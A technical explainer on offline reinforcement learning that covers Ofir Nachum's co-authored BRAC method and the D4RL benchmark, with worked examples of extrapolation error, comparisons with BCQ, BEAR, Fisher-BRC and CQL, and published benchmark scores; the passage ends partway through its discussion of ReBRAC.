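# Ofir Nachum's work on offline reinforcement learning: BRAC and the D4RL benchmark

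## What goes wrong when an agent learns only from recorded data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and does not act until training is over. Ofir Nachum, a machine learning researcher then at Google, co-wrote two early works on the subject. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) introduced BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic), a framework that penalizes a policy for departing from the behavior in the data. A few months later, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provided a collection of datasets and simulated tasks for comparing methods. Both works respond to a failure that appears when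 ordinary reinforcement learning methods are trained only on recorded data.

A commuter driving to work is a simple example. The state is everything relevant to the next decision, here the junction the car has reached, the time and the traffic. The action is the direction the driver takes at that junction. After each stretch of road, the driver receives a reward, a number that is higher when the stretch took less time. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of going straight on at the station. A slow bridge later in the trip also matters, so the goal is to maximize the sum of all future rewards. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step into the future. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its full value.

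The Q-function puts a figure on a single choice. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, give the recursion that it satisfies:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The value of a turn is the reward for the next stretch plus the discounted value of the policy's action at the following junction. Many methods use two neural networks, a critic that learns the Q-function and an actor that outputs actions. Training adjusts the actor toward actions to which the critic assigns high values.

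An online learner tries an action, adds the result to its data, updates its policy and acts again. An offline learner has only data recorded in the past. The behavior policy is the distribution of actions in that data, given the state. Wu and colleagues define it this way so that it exists even when several different policies collected the data.

### Why anyone would forgo trial and error

An untrained policy makes bad decisions, and in many settings those decisions can harm people. Levine and colleagues describe a medical case in which the actions are tests and treatments, and the data are real patients' histories, including their physicians' decisions. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and a half-trained one could not be allowed to experiment. Wu and colleagues also mention health, along with recommendation systems, where a company may collect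 years of logs but deploy new policies only rarely and after long testing. Fu and colleagues add robotics and autonomous driving. *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 post by Tucker and Levine on Google's research blog, says that collecting data by trial and error can be "costly, time consuming, or even irresponsible".

Recorded data can help even when an agent can practice safely, as robots often can. A robot would need an enormous amount of practice to learn to cook in any home, and records from its earlier tasks could supply much of it. Training without exploration doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will be safe when it is used.

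The agent can learn only about what the records cover. If no recorded driver ever took the fast road, no algorithm can discover it. The agent could copy the recorded drivers, which is called behavior cloning, but it would seldom do much better than they did. To improve on them, its policy has to differ from theirs somewhere. It then depends on an estimate of what would have happened if, for example, a driver had turned left where drivers nearly always went straight.

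### How one bad estimate spreads

Suppose 1,000 recorded trips pass through one junction. The driver took the main road (action A) on 990 of them and a side street (action B) on the other 10. A's true value, counting all discounted future reward, is 10, and B's is 5. The critic correctly estimates A's value as 10 but overestimates B's as 14.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called mistakes like this extrapolation error and traced them to several causes. The data may contain no similar action, so the network's output is a guess based on very different cases. A few records can also misrepresent what usually follows an action. For example, the ten drivers on the side street may all have met green lights. And because training samples the records uniformly, errors on those ten trips add little to the training loss compared with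 errors on the other 990.

To update its estimate for an earlier state, the critic needs a target, and it computes the target from its own estimates:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the records, but a′ is the action that the current policy would choose at s′. The targets are sound as long as the policy chooses A. But training moves the policy toward the action the critic rates highest, which is B, rated 14 against 10 for A. Once the policy switches to B, the targets contain 14, although the best action is truly worth 10.

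B appears better than A by 4. B's estimate is 9 too high, but only 4 above the most a driver can really obtain at the junction. At a discount of 0.99, the target for the state one step earlier is therefore too high by 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. Once the estimate for that state settles at its target, the error spreads to the state before it, and so on. The excess is still about 3.62 ten steps before the junction and about 1.46 a hundred steps before it. Every road that leads to the junction now looks better than it is, and a driver who follows the policy will earn 5 at the junction, where nearly all the recorded drivers earned 10.

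An online learner would take the side street, collect about 5 and add the trip to its records. After enough such trips, its estimate for B would fall below 10. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even help online, because they send the agent to places where it has little data. An offline learner has only the ten recorded trips, so it can't correct its estimate this way. This can do harm even if the critic's errors aren't biased upward on average, because picking the highest of many noisy estimates favors those that happen to be too high.

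Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote the accumulation as an inequality. Let ζₖ be the distance between the critic's estimate after k rounds of training and the true value under the best possible policy, and let δₖ be the fresh error that round k makes in fitting its targets. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

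Each round of training can carry over the worst error at the next state, multiplied by the discount factor, and add a new error. The new error is likely to be large for actions missing from the data, because training never corrects it there.

Experiments with simulated robots show how severe the effect can be. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents with DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on the same growing body of data. One agent produced the data by acting, and the other only trained on them. The agent that did not act performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged from the true values. When trained on a million steps of expert behavior, the agent soon drifted to actions the expert never took and failed to learn. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on expert data for another simulated robot. The agent's returns were negative while its value estimates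 were large and positive, and enlarging the dataset did not fix this. A larger logbook would help at the junction because it would include more trips down the side street, but a robot's joints accept a continuum of actions, and an expert's records leave most of it empty however long they run.

Learning only from recorded data is risky when the dataset is narrow and the policy is free to choose actions outside it, but it does not always fail. Kumar and colleagues also found that ordinary methods often do well on data from a purely random policy, which takes every action equally often. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a robotic grasping system that learned effective strategies by Q-learning from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice online improved it considerably.

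### Shift in actions and shift in states

Researchers call the underlying problem distributional shift, which is the difference between the states and actions in the data and those that the learned policy produces. At the junction, only the action has shifted, because the records cover the junction thoroughly but lack trips down the side street. Levine and colleagues explain that only this shift in actions matters during training, because the critic computes its targets only at recorded states.

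The shift in states occurs when the policy acts. A driver who takes the side street arrives in a neighborhood that the logbook barely covers. The policy has little basis for choosing the next turn there, so one mistake can lead to another. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues. Suppose the data give the best action for every recorded state, and a policy trained to copy those actions errs with probability ε in states like the recorded ones. Over a trip of H steps, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, since an early mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the mistakes continue to the end. If the learner can also visit states under its own policy and obtain the best action for those, the guarantee grows only as Hε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1. These are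 worst-case figures, and where wrong turns are easy to correct, a lost driver would often find the way back.

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) still describes distributional shift as the key challenge of offline reinforcement learning and lists BRAC among the methods that mitigate it.

### Two remedies: BCQ and BEAR

By 2019 researchers had proposed several ways of keeping a policy close to its data. BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), by Fujimoto and colleagues, restricts which actions the policy can choose. It first trains a generative model to produce actions similar to those recorded in a given state. To choose an action, BCQ draws n candidates from this model, uses another network to adjust each by at most a small amount Φ, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. BCQ is close to behavior cloning with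 one candidate and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the allowed adjustment grow. It also trains two critics and weights its targets toward the lower of their estimates, which penalizes actions on which they disagree.

At the junction, a model that reproduces the records proposes the side street, B, 1% of the time. B is among the candidates about 10% of the time with ten draws and about 63% of the time with a hundred. When B is a candidate and both critics estimate its value at 14, BCQ chooses it. The restriction makes the error rarer, but how much rarer depends on settings such as the number of draws.

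Kumar and colleagues thought BCQ was too strict in another way. If the recorded drivers chose at random among many roads, a policy that has to resemble them also drives at random, even when the logbook shows which road is best. Their method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), is meant only to keep the policy within the range of recorded actions. In the theory behind it, the policy must give no probability to an action whose frequency in the data falls below a threshold, but may put all its probability on any one of the others. At the junction, a threshold above 1% excludes B and the error that comes with it, while a threshold below 1% admits both. Widening the set of permitted policies admits more error, but narrowing it may exclude the best policy, and Kumar and colleagues proved a bound that expresses this trade-off.

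Because the range of recorded actions can't be measured directly, BEAR compares a few actions from the policy with a few from the data, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With small samples, MMD responds mainly to actions outside the recorded range and much less to differences in how often actions occur. BEAR adds MMD to the actor's objective as a penalty, and training raises the penalty's weight when MMD exceeds a set limit and lowers it otherwise.

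Each team reported success with its own method. Fujimoto and colleagues found that BCQ was the only algorithm they tested that matched or outperformed the behavior policy on every task. Kumar and colleagues then used a million steps of data from a partly trained policy and found that BEAR did much better than BCQ, which often did about as well as plain behavior cloning. They acknowledged that BEAR's performance also sometimes declined over long training runs. But BEAR and BCQ differ in several ways, including the constraint, the number of critics and how they handle the penalty, so comparing them could not show which difference mattered. Wu and colleagues built BRAC to test those choices one at a time.

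### Who wrote BRAC and D4RL

Yifan Wu of Carnegie Mellon University, the first author of the BRAC paper, worked on it with George Tucker and Nachum while an intern at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. The three had already written a paper together on another problem in reinforcement learning. D4RL has five authors: Justin Fu and Aviral Kumar of the University of California, Berkeley, Nachum and Tucker of Google Brain, and Sergey Levine, who belonged to both institutions. Fu, Kumar, Tucker and Levine also wrote BEAR, in which they thanked Nachum for comments on a draft. Tucker and Levine credit Nachum with "contributions" to a collaboration with Berkeley doctoral students.

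dblp's *Ofir Nachum*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, lists many more papers on learning from recorded data, among them RL Unplugged, another benchmark for offline reinforcement learning from 2020, with a largely different team. Nachum has since moved to OpenAI, the affiliation that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give.

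## How does BRAC keep a policy close to its data, and which details matter?

BRAC is an ordinary actor-critic method with a penalty for departing from the data. Wu and colleagues could change one part, such as how that departure is measured or the number of critics, without changing the rest.

### The two objectives

Training alternates between the critic and the actor. The critic minimizes a squared error, averaged over the recorded steps:

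( r + γ · [Q̄(s′, a′) − α · D(π(·|s′), π_b(·|s′))] − Q(s, a) )²

Everything except Q(s, a) is the target, which differs from the ordinary target only by the penalty. The divergence D measures how far the learned policy π is from the behavior policy π_b in the state s′. It is zero when the two policies have the same action probabilities in that state. The weight α sets how heavily a given divergence is penalized. Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the targets from jumping with every update.

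The actor maximizes the following quantity, averaged over the recorded states, where a″ is an action drawn from the policy:

E[Q(s, a″)] − α · D(π(·|s), π_b(·|s))

The Q term pulls the policy toward highly rated actions, and the D term pulls it back toward the recorded ones.

BRAC has two variants. The value penalty uses the same penalty weight α in the critic's target and the actor's objective, while policy regularization sets α to zero in the critic's target. Under policy regularization, the actor's penalty therefore depends only on how far it departs from the data in the current state. With a value penalty, the Q-function also includes the penalties that the policy will incur later. For example, a driving policy would avoid a road that leads to junctions where it strays from the recorded drivers' choices, even if many of those drivers took that road.

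### The penalty at the junction

The KL divergence is the average of log π(a|s) − log π_b(a|s) over actions drawn from the learned policy. For a single state with fixed value estimates, the policy that maximizes the actor's objective then has a simple form, which *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The policy weights each action by its share in the records times a factor that grows with its estimated value. At the commuter's junction, 99% of the recorded drivers took the main road (A, rated 10) and 1% took the side street (B, rated 14), so the odds of B against A are e^(4/α) to 99. The table gives the resulting probability of B and the driver's average reward under the policy, both if B is really worth 5, as before, and if it is worth 14, as the critic estimates.

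| α | Probability of B | Average value if B is worth 5 | Average value if B is worth 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.98% | 5.00 | 14.00 |
| 1 | 36% | 8.22 | 11.42 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 9.82 | 10.15 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 9.93 | 10.06 |

A strong penalty prevents nearly all the damage if B is worth 5. But if B is worth 14, the same penalty prevents nearly all of the improvement, and at α = 3 the driver gains only 0.15 out of a possible 4. The formula has no term for how reliable the critic's estimate is, so a rare action gets the same penalty whether or not its estimate is sound.

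*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this loss. When the behavior policy gives any probability to inferior actions, a KL-penalized policy is strictly worse than the best one, because the exponential factor never reaches zero. The loss can be tiny, though. At α = 0.3, the policy takes A only about once in 6,000 trips.

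The two variants also produce different values in this example. At α = 1 and ignoring the discount, policy regularization passes an average value of 11.42 back to the state before the junction, compared with 14 without any penalty. A value penalty subtracts the divergence, about 0.99, and passes back 10.43. If B is really worth 5, the best action is worth 10, so the value penalty reduces the overestimate from 1.42 to 0.43.

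### Measuring the distance from the data

The dataset contains actions but not the probabilities with which they were chosen, and in a continuous task it seldom contains several actions for the same state. Wu and colleagues tried four ways of estimating the divergence.

MMD (maximum mean discrepancy), the measure used in BEAR, compares a group of actions from the learned policy with a group from the behavior policy. It adds the average similarity between pairs within each group, then subtracts twice the average similarity between pairs across the groups. This takes several behavior actions for each state, so BRAC first trains a copy of the behavior policy by behavior cloning and samples the actions from it. The usual form of KL divergence, called primal, needs the clone's probabilities because its formula contains log π_b(a|s) for actions chosen by the learned policy.

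KL divergence also has a dual form, which needs no clone. It expresses the divergence as the largest value that a certain formula can reach over all possible scoring functions g. A separate neural network, the discriminator, learns g from actions in the dataset and actions from the policy. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, has a dual form too:

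W(p, q) = max over g of E_p[g(a)] − E_q[g(a)]

In the Wasserstein dual form, the discriminator g may not change faster than the action does. Both dual forms make training more delicate, because the actor is trained to minimize the same quantity that the discriminator is trained to maximize. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) later showed how to apply a Wasserstein penalty without a discriminator.

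### Earlier methods as special cases

Wu and colleagues could use these parts to rebuild the methods they wanted to compare. BEAR is policy regularization with MMD, four critics and an α that adapts during training. Its targets use 0.75 times the lowest of the four estimates plus 0.25 times the highest. BCQ uses the same weighting with two critics but has no penalty (α = 0 in both objectives). It restricts the policy to slightly adjusted candidate actions from a clone of the behavior policy.

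KL-control is an older family of methods that penalize KL divergence from a reference policy. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had applied it to recorded dialogue in 2019, and in BRAC's terms their method is a value penalty with KL divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes how training language models from human feedback often involves a similar penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model and which developers place either in the reward or directly in the training loss. That choice is much like the one between BRAC's two variants. However, the language model usually produces new text throughout training, and its reference is a known model rather than a clone estimated from records.

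### The experiments

Wu and colleagues used four robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), each of which has to move forward. For each robot, they trained a policy online with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method, and stopped once it reached modest performance. They then used this partly trained policy to collect five datasets of 1 million steps each. In one dataset, the policy acted without added noise. In each of the other four, 40% of the steps came from the policy with added noise, 40% from the policy alone and 20% from purely random actions. The noise was either an occasional random action or a small disturbance to every action, each at two levels.

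For every variant and every robot, the team searched a grid of six learning rates for the actor and five penalty strengths. They kept the combination with the best average over the robot's five datasets and reported results over five random seeds. These are the average total rewards for Walker2d on the data without noise:

| Policy | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| The partly trained policy that collected the data | 1439 |
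| SAC, trained offline | 132 |
| Behavior cloning | 1334 |
| BCQ | 2095 |
| BEAR | 2646 |
| BRAC, value penalty with KL | 2907 |

Cloning roughly reproduced the policy in the data, and BRAC doubled that policy's reward. SAC, which has no penalty for leaving the data, failed here and on Ant and Hopper, but on HalfCheetah it scored between 5093 and 6174, well above the data-collecting policy's 4206. BCQ beat the data-collecting policy on every dataset but always scored below BRAC with the KL value penalty. The comparison may be slightly unfair to BCQ, because the team tuned only one BCQ-specific setting, the size of the adjustment, and acknowledged that tuning others might help.

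### Which choices mattered

BEAR's adaptive weight, α, turned out to be unnecessary. At the recommended limit on MMD, Wu and colleagues saw α rise throughout training, which means the policy almost never satisfied the limit. BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty rather than enforcing a constraint. A fixed α performed modestly but consistently better.

The elaborate combination of critics wasn't needed either. A single critic sometimes failed, notably on Walker2d, but four were only marginally better than two. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates worked slightly better than the weighted mixture, except on Hopper.

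The value penalty did slightly better than policy regularization in most cases. With KL divergence, its average was higher on 19 of the 20 datasets, by 6% to 13% on Walker2d but by at most about 4% on HalfCheetah. But it was somewhat more sensitive to the learning rate and the penalty's weight, so the advantage might disappear without careful tuning.

No divergence was consistently best. Among the value-penalty variants, MMD scored highest on four of the five Ant datasets and KL on four of the five Hopper datasets. The dual forms reached similar scores but were more sensitive to their settings. These results went against Kumar and colleagues' argument for MMD, which was that a policy should stay within the range of recorded actions without having to match their frequencies. Wu and colleagues also briefly tried two divergences designed for that purpose and saw no clear benefit. They suspected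 that the noise in their data produced a greater variety of states than of actions within any one state, which would leave little difference between staying within the range of actions and matching their frequencies.

Comparisons of this kind can also mislead when the divergences share settings, because the useful range of α depends on the divergence. Nachum and his coauthors searched from 0.1 to 10 for KL and from 3 to 300 for MMD. Early on, they made the mistake of using the best MMD settings for KL, which made KL look worse. The difference vanished once they tuned each separately. They concluded that proper settings may matter more than any of the design choices they had compared.

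These findings come from a narrow range of data. Every dataset for a given robot came from one mediocre policy, with or without random variation, rather than from a mix of several competent ones. The team also chose its settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a developer with only logged data could not do. In preliminary trials with smaller datasets, the team struggled to find settings that worked across random seeds.

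The choice of divergence did matter more on mixed data. *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) compared KL and MMD on six datasets. They performed similarly on two, and KL was slightly better on another two. On the last two, which combined data from a mediocre policy and an expert, KL was far better, and MMD did no better than behavior cloning.

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure with a behavior policy whose actions cluster around −2 and 2. A learned policy with a single narrow peak gets its lowest MMD by aiming near 0, between the clusters, where there are hardly any recorded actions. KL divergence penalizes this heavily, but the clone still has to represent both clusters. In *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that a single-peaked clone of mixed data makes the penalty misleading.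 They replace both the clone and the actor with diffusion models, which can represent several peaks.

### Fisher-BRC, a criticism by one of BRAC's authors

Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues, including Nachum, criticize both of BRAC's variants in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (2021). They observe that a penalty on the actor does little to restrain the critic. The critic's errors on unrecorded actions remain uncorrected, and a large enough error can outweigh any fixed penalty. At the junction, α = 3 kept B's probability to 3.7% when the critic rated B at 14. Had the critic rated B at 50, the same penalty would have let that probability rise to 99.98%.

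In related work the same year, Zhang and colleagues proved that the critic's estimates can keep rising even while the policy stays close to the data, under certain assumptions about how the critic generalizes. In their experiments, the estimates diverged on three of six datasets until the researchers added a penalty on the critic's slope.

The value penalty does act on the critic, but Kostrikov and colleagues object that it biases the Q-values, since the critic no longer estimates reward alone. If B really is worth 14, the policy for α = 1 earns 11.42 on average at the junction, but the critic passes back 10.43. This bias is zero where the policy matches the data and grows as the policy departs from the data.

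Their remedy, Fisher-BRC, builds the behavior policy into the critic:

Q(s, a) = O(s, a) + log π_b(a|s)

Here π_b is a clone trained beforehand and then left fixed, and O, the offset, is a neural network. The log density falls steeply for actions unlike the recorded ones, so the critic starts out with low values there. If the offset depended only on the state, the actor could do no better than copy the data. If it were free to take any shape, the critic could extrapolate as wildly as before. Fisher-BRC takes a middle course by adding a penalty to the critic's ordinary squared error:

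λ · E[‖∇ₐO(s, a)‖²]

∇ₐO is the slope of the offset, or how fast the offset changes as the action changes. The slope is the right thing to control because, in tasks with continuous actions such as a steering angle, the actor improves by following the slope of Q. Where the offset is nearly flat, the actor follows only the slope of the log density, which leads back toward the recorded actions. The critic's targets contain no divergence term, so the critic still learns to predict actual reward.

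Fisher-BRC is named after the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the slopes of two log densities. If a policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), its log density has the same slope as Q, because the normalizing constant doesn't depend on the action. Subtracting the slope of log π_b leaves the slope of O, so the penalty equals the Fisher divergence between that policy and the behavior policy. In practice, Fisher-BRC approximates this by evaluating the penalty at the actor's own actions.

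A toy problem illustrates the difference. The agent picks one number, a, between −1 and 1. The reward is |a| − 0.125 if a lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and minus infinity otherwise, so the best actions are the two ends of the permitted range. The data are 1,000 actions spread evenly over the permitted range. BRAC's objective peaked far outside this range, where the reward is minus infinity, when α was small, and near 0, the worst of the recorded actions, when α was large. Fisher-BRC's objective peaked at the two best actions and was less sensitive to its weight λ than BRAC's was to α.

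This result is partly due to the choice of clone. Kostrikov and colleagues modeled the behavior policy as a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle, although the recorded actions had no peak. An exact clone would have had constant density inside the range and zero density outside it, so BRAC's penalty would have excluded the forbidden actions without pulling the policy toward 0. The toy problem shows how an imperfect clone can hurt BRAC, and in realistic tasks every clone is imperfect.

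The main test used 15 D4RL datasets for simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100. Fisher-BRC averaged about 68 and behavior cloning about 45. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which directly lowers the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions, averaged about 58 in the better of two implementations. The largest gain was on data from a mediocre Hopper policy, where Fisher-BRC scored 99.4 and the best competitor 48.8. Fisher-BRC took 7.6 hours to train, including time to train the behavior clone, compared with 16.3 for CQL. With the weight λ set to 0, the method failed on most tasks. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 helped on expert data but hurt performance on mediocre data.

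It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the new critic. Fisher-BRC also used larger networks than standard SAC and added a constant bonus to every reward, which favors staying upright in tasks where a fall ends the episode. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed such implementation changes and saw performance drop sharply on many tasks. Their own method, TD3+BC, leaves the critic's objective alone and adds only a cloning term to the actor's:

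λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here λ weights the Q-value, π(s) is the policy's single action in state s, and a is the recorded action. The method also rescales the state measurements. With these two changes, a standard online method matched the leading offline methods of the time, including Fisher-BRC.

Researchers still disagree about whether the critic needs its own penalty. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one, on the grounds that a weak penalty on the actor lets it drift toward overestimated actions, while a strong penalty makes it copy poor actions. Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) removed the critic's penalty in *ReBRAC-v2*, an update of a successor to BRAC, because the penalty had made little difference in earlier experiments and would have added another weight to tune.

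## What does the D4RL benchmark measure, and what has it shown?

Even simple methods did well on the data that Wu and colleagues used to test BRAC. Fu and colleagues took this as evidence that the usual datasets could not separate simple methods from newly proposed ones. They built D4RL, short for Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning, around the kinds of data a developer is likely to have in practice. Each of its 42 tasks pairs a fixed training dataset with a simulator for testing the finished policy.

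### The data and the tasks

Fu and colleagues looked for properties of real data that they expected to cause problems. One is narrowness, meaning that the records cover few of the possible situations and actions. In their medical example, only very sick patients receive a drug, and few survive, while mildly sick patients go home untreated and nearly all live. An algorithm could infer that the drug kills, because no record shows a very sick patient who did not receive it.

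Undirected data come from people or machines that were pursuing another goal. Logs of ordinary conversations may never show anyone booking a flight, but parts of them could still help train an assistant that books flights. Sparse rewards arrive only when the agent completes a task, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions helped. Suboptimal data contain no expert behavior for the agent to copy.

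The last difficulty is behavior that the learner's policy network cannot represent. A human driver may react to something the camera misses, and a controller with memory can act differently in the same state. This matters for BRAC because its usual penalties depend on a clone of the behavior policy.

| Domain | Tasks | What the agent does | Source of the data | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
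| Maze2D | 3 | Moves a ball to a goal | Route planner and simple controller | Undirected data, controller with memory |
| AntMaze | 6 | Walks a four-legged robot to a goal | Route planner and trained walking policy | Undirected data, sparse rewards, controller with memory |
| Gym-MuJoCo | 12 | Moves one of three simulated robots forward | Random, partly trained and expert policies | Suboptimal or narrow data |
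| Adroit | 12 | Handles objects with a robotic hand | Human demonstrations, clones and expert policies | Narrow data, sparse rewards, human behavior |
| FrankaKitchen | 3 | Operates kitchen objects with a robotic arm | Human demonstrations | Undirected data |
| Flow | 4 | Controls automated cars to keep traffic moving | Model of human driving, or random actions | Behavior hard to represent |
| CARLA | 2 | Drives a car using camera images | Hand-designed controllers | Undirected data, limited view |

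The Gym-MuJoCo tasks are closest to BRAC's original experiments. For each robot, the "medium" dataset holds a million steps from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" dataset adds an equal amount of expert data. Fu and colleagues included such mixtures because they suspected that methods staying close to the behavior policy would fail when some of the behavior was poor.

### AntMaze and stitching

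Stitching means combining parts of different recorded trajectories into a route that no single one contains. Suppose one commuter drives from home to the station and another from the station to the office, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office from home. Each leg takes 100 steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the critic uses the second driver's records to estimate the station's value at about 0.37. It then uses that estimate and the first driver's records to value home at about 0.13. The critic learns from one recorded step at a time, so it doesn't need a record of anyone driving the whole way. Behavior cloning doesn't pass values back between states, and at the station it copies whatever most drivers did there.

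AntMaze tests this with a robot that also has to learn to walk. The robot has four legs and eight joints, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. Fu and colleagues collected the data by training a policy to walk to nearby points and using a planner to give it waypoints through the maze. The three mazes are called umaze, medium and large. In the simplest dataset, the robot always walks from the same start toward the same goal. In the "diverse" datasets, it walks between random places, and in the "play" datasets, it walks between hand-picked ones, which need not include the goal used in the test. Fu and colleagues plotted the recorded paths to check that the hard mazes were solvable, and found that the robot had passed through each corridor several times.

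Researchers disagree about how much stitching these mazes require. In *OGBench*, a later benchmark, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) write that the original D4RL mazes do not challenge an agent's ability to stitch. In *D5RL*, another successor, Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024) write that the mazes do challenge this ability, but find them too easy and too similar. Sergey Levine co-wrote all three benchmark papers.

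### Simulators and scores

D4RL tests policies in simulators, which give accurate scores that any research group can reproduce. Few laboratories can test an experimental driving policy in a real car, for example. Researchers can also use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would perform from data collected by another policy, but Fu and colleagues considered it too unreliable. They cite a 2017 competition on placing advertisements, in which the estimates varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, despite an enormous dataset. Relying on simulators also limits what D4RL covers. Fu and colleagues left out recommendation systems because they thought the available simulators were immature, and they acknowledge that D4RL hardly explores highly random environments, such as financial markets and healthcare.

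The tasks have very different reward scales, so D4RL converts each total reward to a normalized score:

normalized score = 100 · (total reward − random) / (expert − random)

Here "random" is the average total reward of a policy that acts at random, and "expert" is that of a reference expert. On hopper-medium, BRAC with a value penalty earned 990.4, compared with 3234.3 for the expert and about −20 for the random policy. BRAC therefore covered 1010.4 of the 3254.3 points between the random policy and the expert, for a published score of 31.1.

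Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100, and 100 has a different meaning in each domain. In Gym-MuJoCo, it is the performance of a policy trained online. In Maze2D, it is the performance of the controller that collected the data. In AntMaze, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. An AntMaze score is the percentage of attempts in which the robot reaches the goal.

### The first results

Fu and colleagues ran published methods with their default settings wherever possible and averaged three runs of each. These are some of the scores:

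| Dataset | Behavior cloning | BRAC, value penalty | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium-expert | 6.4 | 81.6 | 111.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 0.8 | 98.7 |
| maze2d-large | 5.0 | 40.6 | 12.5 |
| antmaze-umaze | 65.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| pen-expert (Adroit) | 85.1 | −3.0 | 107.0 |
| kitchen-mixed | 47.5 | 0.0 | 51.0 |

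The methods scored differently on the new datasets, but the more complex ones did not always do better. BRAC with a value penalty had the best offline score on walker2d-medium, 81.1, but adding an equal amount of expert data raised it only to 81.6. On Hopper, adding expert data seems to have hurt BRAC, whose score fell from 31.1 to 0.8. It scored about zero on all four of Adroit's expert datasets, where plain behavioral cloning scored between 34.9 and 125.6. It also scored zero on all four medium and large AntMaze tasks. On Maze2D, it had the best score of any method on the largest maze but did worse than a random policy on the smallest.

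CQL, which lowers the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions, was the only method to make much progress on the larger AntMaze tasks, with scores from 14.9 to 61.2. In its simplest form, it adds a term to the critic's loss equal to the average estimate for the policy's actions minus the average estimate for the recorded actions. At the commuter's junction, 99% of the recorded drivers took the main road (rated 10) and the rest took the side street (rated 14), so the average estimate for the recorded actions is 10.04. A policy that always takes the side street makes the term 14 − 10.04 = 3.96. Training can reduce the term by lowering the side street's rating, which corrects the overestimate in the critic itself. Kumar, Tucker and Levine worked on both D4RL and CQL, but Tucker and Nachum had also developed BRAC, so the D4RL team had a stake in both methods.

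Recorded data also had an advantage over trial and error on the AntMaze tasks. Soft actor-critic, trained online, scored zero on all of them, while behavioral cloning scored 65 on the smallest. A robot that starts out moving at random may never reach the goal, so it has no reward to learn from, while the datasets contain walks that reach the goal.

### Whether the idea or the implementation had failed

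BRAC's scores of zero could mean that penalizing departures from the data does not work on hard tasks, or that this version of BRAC was badly set up for them. Wu and colleagues had tuned BRAC separately for each robot, whereas the D4RL team mostly used default settings.

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, returned to BRAC's two penalties with newer engineering. Their method, ReBRAC, builds on TD3+BC, which added a simple cloning term to the actor's objective. ReBRAC's actor maximizes

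Q(s, π(s)) − β₁ · (π(s) − a)²

and its critic learns from the target

r + γ · [Q̄(s′, a′) − β₂ · (a′ − â′)²]

Here a and â′ are the recorded actions in the current and next states, and a′ is the action the policy chooses in the next state. ReBRAC replaces BRAC's divergence with a squared distance from the recorded action, so it doesn't need a clone of the behavior policy. It also tunes β₁ and β₂ separately, whereas BRAC's value penalty had a single weight.

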